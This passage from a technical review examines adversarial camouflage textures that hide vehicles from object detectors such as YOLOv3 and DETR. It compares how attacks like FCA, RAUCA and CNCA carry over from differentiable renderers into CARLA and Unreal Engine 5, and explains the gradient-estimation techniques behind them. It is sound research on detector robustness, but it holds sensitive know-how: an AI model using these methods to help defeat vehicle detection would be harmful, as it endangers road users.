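| CARLA, RAUCA test, other weathers | 81.3 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
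| CARLA, CNCA test | 77.1 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

(The CARLA rows give average precision multiplied by 100.)

Both textures keep between a fifth and a third of their original effect. These shares are less reliable than those for MeshAdv or the Unity experiment, because P@0.5 and average precision are different measures and the two groups used different implementations of Faster R-CNN. The views and weather also changed. In dense fog or at midnight the detector sometimes misses even a normal car, which leaves fewer detections for a texture to prevent. The comparison shows that readers shouldn't expect FCA's published scores to hold in CARLA, but it doesn't show that the renderer caused the loss.

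Converting textures from the Neural Mesh Renderer to CARLA's UV map may also weaken the attacks. It can't always do so, because Zhou and colleagues optimized their own texture through the same renderer, with a network added, and that texture was the strongest of all in CARLA.

Zhou and colleagues printed the textures, stuck them on 1:12 models of the car and photographed each model under several lights and in artificial fog. YOLOv3's average precision was 0.770 for the normal model, 0.756 for DAS, 0.493 for FCA and 0.195 for RAUCA. FCA lowered average precision by 0.277, nearly twice its effect in CARLA.

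Zhou and colleagues think the camera positions made these attacks easier, and the distances support this. They took the photographs from 5 to 15 cm away, equivalent to 0.6 to 1.8 m from a full-size car, while the CARLA cameras were 5 to 20 m away. A low score in CARLA therefore doesn't mean a texture fails under all realistic conditions. The photographs have no random baseline, though, so part of FCA's effect there may again come from unusual paint.

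### Renderers trained to imitate the engine

If the mesh renderer draws the car too simply, an attacker can train a neural network to reproduce the engine's images. The network provides gradients, and the attacker needs the engine only to make training images.

*CAMOU*, an early attack by Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, trains a network to imitate both how a simulator applies a camouflage to a vehicle and how a detector then responds. The attack alternates between training this network, usually called a clone network, to approximate the detector's score and searching for the camouflage with the lowest approximate score. It needs no gradients from the simulator or the detector. However, an error in the clone could come from either the rendering or the detection, and an attacker who wants to target another detector has to train a new clone.

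DTA separates the two. Its Differentiable Transformation Network (DTN) imitates only the engine, and the real detector runs on its output. The network receives a CARLA picture of the car in a known color, with the background removed. From this picture it computes four maps, each with one value per pixel and color channel, which describe how the scene changes the paint. It then applies them to the new texture by basic arithmetic. In the order given by *ACTIVE*'s supplement, this is

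$$x = F_3\cdot\big(\text{ReLU}(\eta - F_1) + F_2\big) + F_4,$$

where $\eta$ is the new texture as it would lie over the car in the picture, $F_1$ to $F_4$ are the maps, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The maps depend only on the reference picture and never on the new texture. Suryanto and colleagues chose this design so that the network couldn't memorize particular textures.

To train the network, they parked a car at 75 places in a CARLA map, photographed it from several sides and repeated this with different flat colors. One color serves as the reference, another as the new texture, and CARLA's picture of the second color is the correct answer. The loss for each pixel is the binary cross-entropy

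$$\ell = -\big[g\log x + (1-g)\log(1-x)\big],$$

where $g$ is the engine's pixel value and $x$ the network's, both between 0 and 1. It is smallest when $x = g$.

In ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues removed the first two maps and found that the last two were enough. What remains is

$$x = F_m\cdot\eta + F_a.$$

This is the earlier lighting formula, $I_p = s_p\sum_t w_{pt}T_t + h_p$, with $F_m$ replacing $s_p$ and $F_a$ replacing $h_p$. For every pixel, the network estimates how strongly the paint shows and how much other light adds to the paint's color, so it can place a tree's shadow on one half of a door, which the Neural Mesh Renderer can't do.

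They also reduced the training colors from 50 to nine: black, white, gray and the six fully saturated primary and secondary colors. This cut the training set from 281,250 to 50,625 images and the training time from 20.4 to 3.7 hours. On 50 random test colors, similarity to the engine's images fell only from 0.986 to 0.985, where 1 means identical.

RAUCA first draws the textured car with the Neural Mesh Renderer, which determines the car's shape and the position of every texel. A network then takes a CARLA image of a white car from the same camera and produces two maps, one multiplied with the rendering and one added to it, to reproduce that scene's shadows, night lighting or fog. Zhou and colleagues named the combination Neural Renderer Plus (NRP).

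They trained it on 69,120 images from 16 weathers, 30 locations, 16 camera positions and nine colors. Their loss is the average cross-entropy over the image multiplied by $hw/s$, where $h$ and $w$ are the image's height and width and $s$ is the number of pixels on the car. If a car fills 5% of the image, this factor makes its error count 20 times as much, because the car would otherwise have little influence on training. The factor lowered the mean error on the car from 7.22 to 6.50 at 5 m and from 6.76 to 5.23 at 20 m, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

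CNCA uses the same design with PyTorch3D in place of the Neural Mesh Renderer, and its network receives both the CARLA image and the PyTorch3D rendering. The texture comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts such as "yellow black graffiti". The attack optimizes an extra vector fed to Stable Diffusion with the prompt, rather than the texels directly, and limits the size of the vector's entries so that the texture still matches the prompt. Lyu and colleagues didn't test CNCA without the learned network, so its results can't show what the network contributes.

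| Method | Reference picture from CARLA | How the pattern gets onto the car | Images for training the renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | Car in a flat color | Flat projection of a repeated tile | Flat colors |
| ACTIVE | Gray car | Projection from three sides | 50,625, nine flat colors |
| RAUCA | White car | Neural Mesh Renderer with UV map | 69,120, nine flat colors, 16 weathers |
| CNCA | Masked car | PyTorch3D with UV map | 69,120, preset colors, 16 weathers |

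One limit of these networks is that a single reference picture doesn't determine both maps. If a pixel on a white car has the value 0.9, the paint may scatter all of that light ($F_m = 0.9$, $F_a = 0$), or almost half of it may be a reflection of the sky ($F_m = 0.5$, $F_a = 0.4$). If the car were painted black, the pixel would be 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The network has to infer the difference from the surroundings and from what it learned about similar surfaces.

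Tone mapping causes another error because the engine's tone curve is S-shaped, while the two maps make each pixel value a linear function of the paint color. In the earlier invented two-texel example, the engine gives sunlit texels with reflectances of 0.60 and 0.20 pixel values that differ by 0.42. A straight line through the values for black and white paint gives a difference of only 0.31. Training would find a better line, but no single line fits the whole curve.

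The flat training colors matter most for adversarial paint. DTA uses them to avoid errors from texture mapping. But an engine blurs a fine pattern with distance and blends it across frames, and neither process changes the inside of a single-color area. The network therefore can't learn these effects from flat-color images, and a similarity of 0.985 on flat colors doesn't show how accurately it would draw an adversarial pattern.

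### World-aligned and UV-mapped paint

FCA used the crudest renderer and did worst among the whole-car attacks in CARLA, but DTA and ACTIVE also apply their paint to the car differently, so the results don't necessarily rank the renderers.

DAS, FCA, RAUCA and CNCA use the car's UV map. DTA and ACTIVE optimize a small square tile and repeat it over the whole surface. In CARLA they apply the tile as a world-aligned texture, so the engine looks up each point's color by its position in space and ignores the UV map. The same tile fits any vehicle, while an FCA texture would have to be remade for another vehicle.

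It is difficult to place the tile the same way during optimization as in CARLA. DTA shifts, scales and rotates a flat sheet of repeated tiles to match the camera, then cuts it to the outline of the car. This works fairly well for a flat door but not for a curved fender, so a stripe that the optimizer placed on the wheel arch may land elsewhere in CARLA.

ACTIVE follows the surface more closely with triplanar mapping. It uses a depth image from CARLA to calculate the position of each pixel's surface point and the direction the surface faces there. It then projects the tile along whichever of the three axes is closest to that direction. For example, if the tile is 1 m wide, a point on a sideways-facing door that is 2.3 m along the lengthwise axis and 0.8 m up gets the color 0.3 m across and 0.8 m up the tile, because the tile repeats every meter. Random shifts and changes of scale during optimization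 make the pattern less dependent on its exact position.

Zhou and colleagues argue that some mismatch remains and weakens both attacks, and they list accurate placement as one of RAUCA's advantages. But repetition may also help an attack, since Suryanto and colleagues point out that a repeated pattern looks more similar from different angles. DTA and ACTIVE's lead over FCA could therefore come from the renderer, the repetition or the loss function, and the published scores don't separate these effects.

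The comparison between RAUCA and ACTIVE has the same problem, and its test conditions also favor RAUCA. Zhou and colleagues optimized their texture under the same 16 weather conditions and the same grid of camera angles and distances as in the first test. ACTIVE optimized its tile on pictures taken from 5 m away at a pitch of 15 degrees.

One of RAUCA's own results suggests that UV mapping contributed little to its lead. When Zhou and colleagues optimized their texture in only one kind of weather, YOLOv3's average precision was 0.42, compared with 0.439 for ACTIVE's tile. Training in many kinds of weather lowered RAUCA's figure to 0.30, so most of its advantage on this detector appeared only with more varied training images.

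### Changing only the optimization renderer

The same experiment comes closest to isolating the renderer. Zhou and colleagues made four textures, with and without the learned network and with one weather or 16. All four used the UV map and the Neural Mesh Renderer's geometry, so neither the mapping nor the conversion to CARLA's format can explain the differences. The scores are YOLOv3's average precision on the finished car:

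| Images used for optimization | Neural Mesh Renderer alone | With the learned network |
|---|---|---|
| One weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 weathers | 0.64 | 0.30 |

These scores appear to come from the first CARLA test, because the 0.30 matches RAUCA's result there. In that test, the normal car scores 0.70 and the random texture 0.623, so a texture made with the Neural Mesh Renderer alone is about as effective as a random one, whichever images the attacker uses. The network improves the attack by 0.18 in one weather condition and by 0.34 in 16.

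Zhou and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but another of their tests gives some idea of the noise. When they slightly changed the weight of the smoothness penalty, the score went from 0.304 to about 0.34. A difference of 0.04, such as that between 0.60 and 0.64, may therefore be noise, but the network's effect is far larger.

The result also shows why more varied training images may not help by themselves. The Neural Mesh Renderer uses its own lights, so in a night scene it puts a brightly lit car on a dark street. Zhou and colleagues suggest that adding more weather conditions only increases the mismatch between car and background and misleads the optimizer. Averaging over conditions, as EOT does, requires a renderer that can show those conditions on the object.

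FCA's loss function probably did not cause its weak results. When Zhou and colleagues used that loss with their own renderer and all 16 weathers, YOLOv3's score was 0.331, compared with 0.555 for the published FCA texture, and Faster R-CNN's was 0.453, compared with 0.654. The published FCA texture is also more effective than both textures that Zhou and colleagues made with the Neural Mesh Renderer alone. Their version of the simple attack may therefore be weaker than necessary, and 0.34 may overstate the gain over a well-tuned version.

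The experiment also doesn't include the four textures' scores in the renderers used to make them. Without those scores, no one can calculate how much of its score each texture kept in the engine, or tell whether the two textures made without the network worked well on their own composites. The experiment does show that a more faithful optimization renderer produces a stronger attack in the engine.

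### Passing CARLA's lights to the mesh renderer

A simpler remedy is to keep the Neural Mesh Renderer and improve its lighting settings. In *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier attacks passed only the positions of the car and camera from CARLA to the mesh renderer. They also pass the strength and color of the ambient and directional light, and the direction of the directional light, so that the rendered car matches the weather.

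MeshAdv's procedure for unknown scenes has the same purpose, but it estimates the lights from a picture, whereas CARLA can supply them directly. In both cases the car gets darker at night and takes on the color of the light at sunset, but it still shows no shadows or reflections from the street.

Jiang and colleagues used this setup to optimize DAS, FCA and a third attack, ASA, again. They then measured average precision over a wide range of locations and views. The images they scored appear to be composites too. The values below are in percent:

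| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65.37 | 73.39 | 56.81 |
| DAS | 57.39 | 65.66 | 50.49 |
| FCA | 56.80 | 68.44 | 47.21 |
| ASA | 41.59 | 65.68 | 44.76 |

(The table in the paper gives FCA's score on YOLOv3 as 456.8, an obvious misprint for the 56.8 in its text.)

FCA lowers the score on Faster R-CNN by only 9.6 points here, compared with 52 on the original composites. The textures may have been unfinished, because the optimization made a single pass through the images with a step size of 0.00001, while Wang and colleagues made five passes with a learning rate of 0.01. The smaller drop is therefore not clear evidence that matching the lights is enough to remove most of the attack's effect without a game engine.

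The paper also breaks the results down by traffic scene, but these figures need checking. The drops listed for the traffic circle almost exactly match the averages over the three attacks in the overall test, which looks like a copying error.

Jiang and colleagues didn't compare textures made with and without the extra light settings, or test the finished textures on a car in CARLA. Doing both would fill a gap in the RAUCA experiment, which compares the mesh renderer's fixed lights with a network that learns shadows, reflections, fog and overall brightness together. If matched lights alone lowered YOLOv3's score in CARLA from 0.64 to near 0.30, most of the problem would be the car's incorrect overall brightness and color. If the score stayed near 0.6, the attacker would need the finer effects that only the network supplies.

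## Published vehicle textures re-rendered in Unreal Engine 5

The CARLA tests of FCA and RAUCA ran on Unreal Engine 4. Phute and colleagues moved the same car, the Audi E-Tron, to Unreal Engine 5.7 and painted it with the published textures CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA. They measured how well the detector DETR found the car in different weather and from different cameras, and compared the results with those for normal paint, a random texture and their own texture.

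RAUCA hid the car better than the random texture did in every condition where DETR detected the randomly textured car at all. FCA did so in only some of these conditions, and CAMOU's lead over the random texture never exceeded 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results don't isolate the effect of the new engine, because the detector and the texture format changed along with it.

### Fitting the old textures to the new car

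CARLA's E-Tron model uses a different UV map from the one the published textures were made for. On CARLA's map, the left and right sides of the car share one part of the texture image, while the published textures use a separate part for each side. Without conversion, the published patterns would appear in the wrong places on the car, and some would be mirrored.

Both versions of the car have the same 23,145 triangles, so Phute and colleagues could copy the texture coordinates triangle by triangle. The two file formats measure the vertical coordinate from opposite ends, so they converted it with $v_{\text{new}} = 1 - v_{\text{old}}$. They did not change the car's size or materials. They then rendered a test texture and confirmed that it covered the car as it did in a reference picture.

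This step should lose almost nothing. However, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* reports that the earlier conversion from the Neural Mesh Renderer's per-triangle textures weakens attacks such as FCA. The original version of RAUCA, which Phute and colleagues cite, needed the same conversion. CAMOU is a repeated square tile, and Phute and colleagues don't explain in their account of the conversion how it became a full texture for this car.

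The test picture shows that the image is in the right place, but not that the attack still works. Rendering the converted FCA texture in the Neural Mesh Renderer again could show whether it still fools YOLOv3.

### Nine weather conditions, one camera

The weather conditions are clear sky at noon, dusk and night, plus rain and fog, each at light, medium and heavy levels. Phute and colleagues set the time of day by changing the angle, color and strength of the main light. They made rain heavier by adding more and faster drops, and also by thickening the fog and slightly dimming the light.

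The paper's main text gives a frontal camera view for the weather tests, but the caption of the results table gives an elevated one. The scores show that the caption is right. With a frontal camera, the clear-noon weather test would be the same as the separate frontal test at clear noon, but FCA scores 1.00 in one and 0.53 in the other.

These are the mAP@50 scores from the elevated camera, where lower means a stronger attack:

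| Weather | Normal | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | Phute and colleagues' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
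| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In five of the nine conditions, the random texture alone lowers the score to 0.10 or less, so low scores there provide little information about the optimized textures. The useful rows are clear noon, light rain, light fog and medium fog, where DETR still detects the randomly painted car in at least some frames.

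At clear noon, CAMOU and FCA have no effect, while RAUCA hides the car completely. RAUCA also scores 0.00 in the other three useful rows, so unusual paint can't explain its success at this camera position. FCA does much better than the random texture in light and medium fog but worse in light rain. CAMOU is close to the random texture in all four useful rows. In heavy fog, DETR always detects the CAMOU car but never the randomly painted one.

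The table in Phute and colleagues' paper shows no loss of effectiveness as the weather changes, although they write that textures which work at clear noon degrade. The two textures that work at noon also work in the other eight conditions, and no texture scores higher in any other weather than at noon. The clear losses occur when the camera moves.

Earlier tests in CARLA also found DETR sensitive to random paint. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 detectors on vehicles there, with 7,200 images for each texture in ten kinds of weather. DETR's mAP@50 fell from 0.636 with normal paint to 0.114 with a random texture. Most of the other detectors stayed above 0.4, and Deformable DETR, a later variant, only fell from 0.827 to 0.642. Phute and colleagues chose DETR because it is widely used and easy to obtain, but it is poorly suited to distinguishing optimized paint from paint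 that is merely strange.

Dark images seem to make this worse, so how the engine saves images may also matter. On Windows, Unreal automatically applies the usual brightness encoding for monitors. On a Linux server without a screen, it saves the raw light values unless the user forces the encoding. A raw value of 0.20 becomes about 0.48 when encoded. Repeating the noon test on such a server without this setting would give DETR much darker images from the same engine and scene. Phute and colleagues supply a configuration that corrects this.

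### Why most weather scores are 0 or 1

Each weather score comes from 48 frames in which neither the camera nor the car moves. The frames are nearly identical, so a texture that fools DETR in one will usually fool it in all. Of the 45 scores for altered cars in the table, 36 are exactly 0.00 or 1.00. Seven of the other nine are from the rain tests, where falling drops make each frame slightly different.

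A small change in the image can therefore move the score from 1.00 to 0.00 if it lowers DETR's confidence in the car from just above the detection threshold to just below it. FCA's score fell from 1.00 at clear noon to 0.06 in light fog, perhaps for this reason, so the drop isn't good evidence that fog makes FCA much stronger. Several cameras in each kind of weather would give a more reliable answer than more frames from one camera.

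The elevated view also favors Phute and colleagues' own texture. They optimized it from this camera at clear noon to make DETR label the car a suitcase, with no limit on the color change. Its nine zeros show that the texture still works when the weather changes, at the viewpoint it was made for.

### Four other camera paths

At clear noon, Phute and colleagues also used a frontal camera and three moving ones. The tight orbit circles the car at roughly 5 to 10 m over 96 frames, and the wide orbit at 20 to 30 m over 120 frames. The flyover passes the car in a straight line over 120 frames, at distances from about 6 to 30 m and with a changing tilt. The scores from these moving cameras are therefore based on far more varied images than the weather scores.

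| Camera path | Normal | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | Phute and colleagues' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Mean of all four | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
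| Mean of the three moving paths | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Phute and colleagues report means of 0.46 for RAUCA and 0.71 for their own texture as results for moving cameras, but the figures include the frontal camera, which doesn't move. Without that camera, RAUCA is the only texture with a lower mean than the random one. Their own texture has the highest mean of the five altered cars, although it was the only one optimized against DETR. It was optimized to fool DETR from one direction, and most of the effect was lost from other directions.

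The other textures' scores, from 0.76 to 0.83, are too close to rank. The comparison also included only one random texture, and another could have scored somewhat higher or lower. RAUCA's lead over the random texture is more convincing on the wide orbit (0.49 against 0.95) than on the flyover (0.55 against 0.64).

On the wide orbit, the random texture and Phute and colleagues' own texture both score 0.95. This may be because texture filtering at 20 to 30 m blurs unrelated texels into an almost even color. RAUCA penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, so its pattern may have larger shapes that remain visible at this distance.

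RAUCA does slightly better on the wide orbit than on the tight one, even though Zhou and colleagues optimized it for distances of 5 to 20 m, a range that covers the tight orbit but little of the wide one. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain RAUCA's weaker performance.

Phute and colleagues take DETR's own box around the normal car as the true box in each frame, so the normal car should always score 1.00. However, it scores 0.89 on the flyover and 0.94 on the tight orbit, probably because frames in which DETR missed the normal car count as failures for every texture. If so, up to 0.11 of a texture's apparent effect on the flyover would come from those frames rather than from the texture.

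### Renderer, detector and format changed together

For each of the published textures, at least three things differ between optimization and this test:

| Texture | Detector during optimization | Optimization renderer | Format during optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMOU | Mask R-CNN | Network that imitates simulator and detector | Repeated tile |
| FCA | YOLOv3 | Neural Mesh Renderer | Small texture for each triangle |
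| RAUCA | YOLOv3 | Neural Mesh Renderer with a learned network | Small texture for each triangle |
| Test of all three | DETR | Unreal Engine 5.7 for evaluation | UV map |

If FCA fails at clear noon, the cause may be the engine, a difference between the features DETR and YOLOv3 respond to, or damage to the pattern during a conversion. CAMOU is even weaker evidence about differentiable renderers because it attacked Mask R-CNN through a clone network instead, as *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes.

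A successful attack is easier to interpret here than a failed one. RAUCA's texture kept the car from being detected in the elevated camera view in Unreal Engine 5.7 despite all three changes, so none of them was enough to defeat the attack at that view. The result also makes it unlikely that the new UV map scrambled the published textures, because the FCA and RAUCA textures went through the same final conversion.

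No one can calculate a retained share from this test, because neither Phute and colleagues nor the original papers on FCA and RAUCA report DETR's scores in the optimization renderers. The nearest comparison is with Deformable DETR, which Zhou and colleagues used in CARLA with Unreal Engine 4. The table gives the drop in average precision from the normal car:

| Test | Random | FCA | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|
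| Unreal Engine 4, Deformable DETR, 16 weathers | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Unreal Engine 5.7, DETR, three moving paths at clear noon | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

In both engines, FCA has about the same effect as random paint, and RAUCA has a much larger one. This is weak evidence, because random paint affects DETR and Deformable DETR very differently and the weather also differs. Still, it doesn't suggest that the newer engine drastically changed the effectiveness of textures already tested in the older one. FCA probably lost more of its effectiveness earlier, when it first moved from composites to CARLA.

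Phute and colleagues also say that their ranking, with RAUCA strongest and CAMOU weakest, agrees with the results of Zhou and colleagues. It does for RAUCA and FCA, but Zhou and colleagues did not test CAMOU.

Results can vary just as much within Unreal Engine 4. In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, the same research group later retested the published FCA texture on Deformable DETR. Average precision fell from 0.744 to 0.318, almost twice the drop in the first test. Between the tests, the group had changed the sun heights and, for the images used in optimization, replaced the car-paint material with a sticker-like one. It isn't clear whether the test images also used this material. A change in lighting or gloss may therefore affect a score more than a change in engine version.

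Lian and colleagues also found that a collection of attacks, including CAMOU and FCA, had weaker effects in CARLA than the original papers report. They attribute this to newer detectors and more demanding test conditions rather than the renderer. When they left out rain, snow, fog, night and distant cameras, several of the attacks worked better against YOLOv7. This explanation would also fit the camera-path results in Unreal Engine 5.7, but it would not account for FCA's failure at clear noon.

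Two more tests would separate most of these causes. Running YOLOv3 on the existing Unreal Engine 5.7 frames would remove the change of detector for FCA and RAUCA. Running DETR on the same car, textures and camera paths rendered in Unreal Engine 4 would show the effect of the newer engine.

### One hundred attacks made for the condition they were tested in

Phute and colleagues also optimized new textures for ten kinds of objects, from cars and buses to fire hydrants. Combining these objects with nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four optimization algorithms and three detectors (DETR, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11) gives 5,400 possible configurations. The researchers tested 100 of these, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which uses the options within each category about equally often.

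Without the 14 configurations in which the detector missed even the normal object, 86 remain. The attack brought mAP@50 below 0.5 in 40 of them (46.5%), and lowered it by at least 0.10 in 62 (72.1%). The results depended strongly on the object:

| Object | Score below 0.5 | Score lowered by at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Bus | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
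| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Car | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognize people and hydrants mainly by their outlines, which paint can't change. There is also a simpler explanation for the pedestrian, since the attack could alter only the clothes. Each object appeared in only one scene, so the difficulty of the background may account for some of the differences.

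To compare the factors, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of success from all five. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted:

| Factor | Loss of fit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Optimization algorithm | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

Only the object and the camera path had statistically significant effects. The attack succeeded in 78% of configurations with the elevated camera, 65% with the tight orbit, 45% with the wide orbit, 41% with the frontal camera and 20% with the flyover. Only the elevated camera fits Phute and colleagues' description of static cameras as the easiest to attack. They also used that camera for all nine weather tests of the published textures.

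The p-values are rough because the model has 26 variables for 86 results, and Phute and colleagues stabilized it with a penalty that the standard significance test doesn't account for. A factor that isn't statistically significant may still matter. For example, the success rate was 56% for Faster R-CNN and 38% for YOLOv11, but with about 29 configurations per detector, this 18-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points.

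Phute and colleagues scored each texture in the same weather and along the same camera path they had used to optimize it. Their weather result suggests that an attacker can find a suitable texture for a foggy street or a sunny one, but it doesn't show whether a texture made for sun will work in fog. A painted car has to keep the same texture in both, as the cars did in the tests of the published textures.

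Random paint may also explain some of the 40 successes. Every attack started from random noise, which may have hidden some of the objects before the first optimization step, as it hid the E-Tron at night. Phute and colleagues report no scores for the unoptimized noise. All four algorithms had similar success rates, between 41% and 57%, even though the weakest, FGSM, computed only four gradients per texture and the most thorough, AutoAttack, computed 80. If optimization caused most of the successes, one would expect 20 times as many gradients to make a clearer difference.

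## Attacks optimized on the engine's own images

Most attackers discussed so far finished their textures before a game engine rendered them. An attacker who can run the engine may also use its images during optimization. The engine provides no gradients, so the attacker has to estimate them by rendering many slightly changed versions of the scene, or take them from a differentiable renderer that renders the same object.

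The best evidence that optimizing on the engine's own images helps comes from flat patches in CARLA. A patch optimized without CARLA's images barely affected the detector. When the same optimizer used those images, it reduced the detector's average precision to zero.

### Search without gradients

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attacked two image classifiers through Blender. It changed 14 scene parameters rather than optimizing a texture: the object's color, position and rotation (three parameters each), the strengths of two lights, and the position of one of them.

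To learn how the number $X_d$ affects the classifier, they rendered the scene once with a slightly higher value and once with a slightly lower one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_d} \approx \frac{L(X+\delta e_d)-L(X-\delta e_d)}{2\delta}.$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the true class, $e_d$ picks out the number to change, and $\delta$ is 0.0001. The attack lowers $L$. If the probability is 0.8001 with a slightly brighter lamp and 0.7999 with a slightly dimmer one, the slope is 1, so the attacker dims the lamp. Zeng and colleagues also penalized visible changes to the image.

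They used 102 renderings that the classifiers recognized with high confidence. The attack fooled AlexNet on 14 of them within 500 steps and ResNet-34 on 6 within 200 steps. Changing pixels directly, with the same step limits, fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102. They also attacked a model that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, stopping after 500 steps to save computation, and succeeded on 22 of 100 images.

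The missing gradients may not be the main reason for these low success rates. Zeng and colleagues attacked the same classifiers through a differentiable renderer too, where the gradients come from the renderer itself:

| What the attacker could change | Renderer | AlexNet fooled | ResNet-34 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 scene settings | Blender | 14% | 6% |
| Lighting | Differentiable | 30% | 14% |
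| Material | Differentiable | 19% | 3% |
| Surface direction at each pixel | Differentiable | 89% | 88% |
| Lighting, material and surface direction | Differentiable | 94% | 95% |

Attacks on lighting and material, which affect many pixels at once, often failed even with gradients. The high scores came from attacks on surface normals, which the attacker could set separately for each pixel. An attacker with only 14 settings for the whole scene would therefore probably have struggled in a differentiable renderer too. This comparison is rough because the images, the number of steps and the limits on visible change differed between the renderers.

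A texture gives the attacker much more freedom, but it makes this kind of search slower. A full step takes two renders per value, or 28 renders for 14 settings. A texture of 1,024 by 1,024 texels has about 3.1 million color values, so a full step takes about 6.3 million renders. At 100 renders per second, one step for one camera position takes more than 17 hours.

The attacker can use fewer renders per step by updating only a random subset of the values, as Zeng and colleagues allow, or by using a coarser pattern. A tile of 16 by 16 colors needs 1,536 renders per step, or about 15 seconds at the same speed, but it can't show fine detail. The attacker can also change all texels at once in a random direction. That takes only two renders, but it measures the slope along just one direction in a space of 3.1 million dimensions.

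Game engines also make the slope harder to estimate. If an engine saves its images with 256 brightness levels, rounding usually erases a change of 0.0001 in a texel. Moving rain or temporal antialiasing can also change the image between two renders of the same texture, and dividing by $2\delta$ magnifies the resulting error. A larger $\delta$ reduces both problems but gives a less accurate slope.

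Gradient-free search therefore seems better suited to refining an existing texture than to creating one. Meloni proposes fine-tuning a finished object in the target renderer, which would use the search this way, ideally adjusting only a few values.

### The engine's image with a borrowed gradient

The second approach needs only one engine render per view and step. Let $E(T)$ be the engine's image of an object with texture $T$, and $R(T)$ the image that a differentiable renderer draws from the same camera. The attacker gives the detector

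$$I = R(T) + \text{sg}\big[E(T)-R(T)\big],$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes derivatives. In the forward pass the two copies of $R(T)$ cancel, so the detector sees exactly the engine's image. In the backward pass the bracket drops out, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} \approx \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\right|_{I=E(T)}\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial T}.$$

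The detector's gradient with respect to the pixels is exact for the engine's image. Only the derivative of the pixels with respect to the texels comes from the differentiable approximation of the engine.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) calls this a straight-through estimator. Earlier attackers used the same technique, under the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, to defeat defenses that put a non-differentiable filter in front of a model.

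We can illustrate one update with the earlier two-texel example. Texel A has a reflectance of 0.60 and is in shadow in the engine, so its pixel value is 0.054. The stand-in has no cast shadows, so it renders the same texel at 0.54. Suppose the detector's confidence in the car is $L = 1-(I-0.3)^2$, where $I$ is the pixel value, which peaks at $I = 0.3$. The attacker lowers $L$ with a step size of 0.1.

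| Method | Pixel value | Slope of $L$ for the pixel | Slope for the texel | New reflectance | $L$ in the engine afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in only | 0.54 | −0.48 | −0.43 | 0.643 | 0.9434 |
| Straight-through | 0.054 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.556 | 0.9360 |
| Exact engine gradient | 0.054 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.592 | 0.9390 |

Before the step, $L$ is 0.9397 in the engine. With the stand-in alone, the attacker brightens the texel, because the stand-in's pixel is already brighter than 0.3 and brightening it further lowers the detector's confidence. In the engine, the pixel is darker than 0.3, so the same step moves it toward 0.3 and raises the confidence. The straight-through step darkens the texel and lowers the confidence. Its slope has the right sign but is about five times too large, because the stand-in assumes full sunlight.

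Xu and colleagues argue that the estimated gradient always has the right sign, which suits attacks such as PGD that use only the sign. The argument assumes that brightening a pixel in the digital image also brightens the corresponding pixel in the final image. It can fail when a texel appears in several pixels or views.

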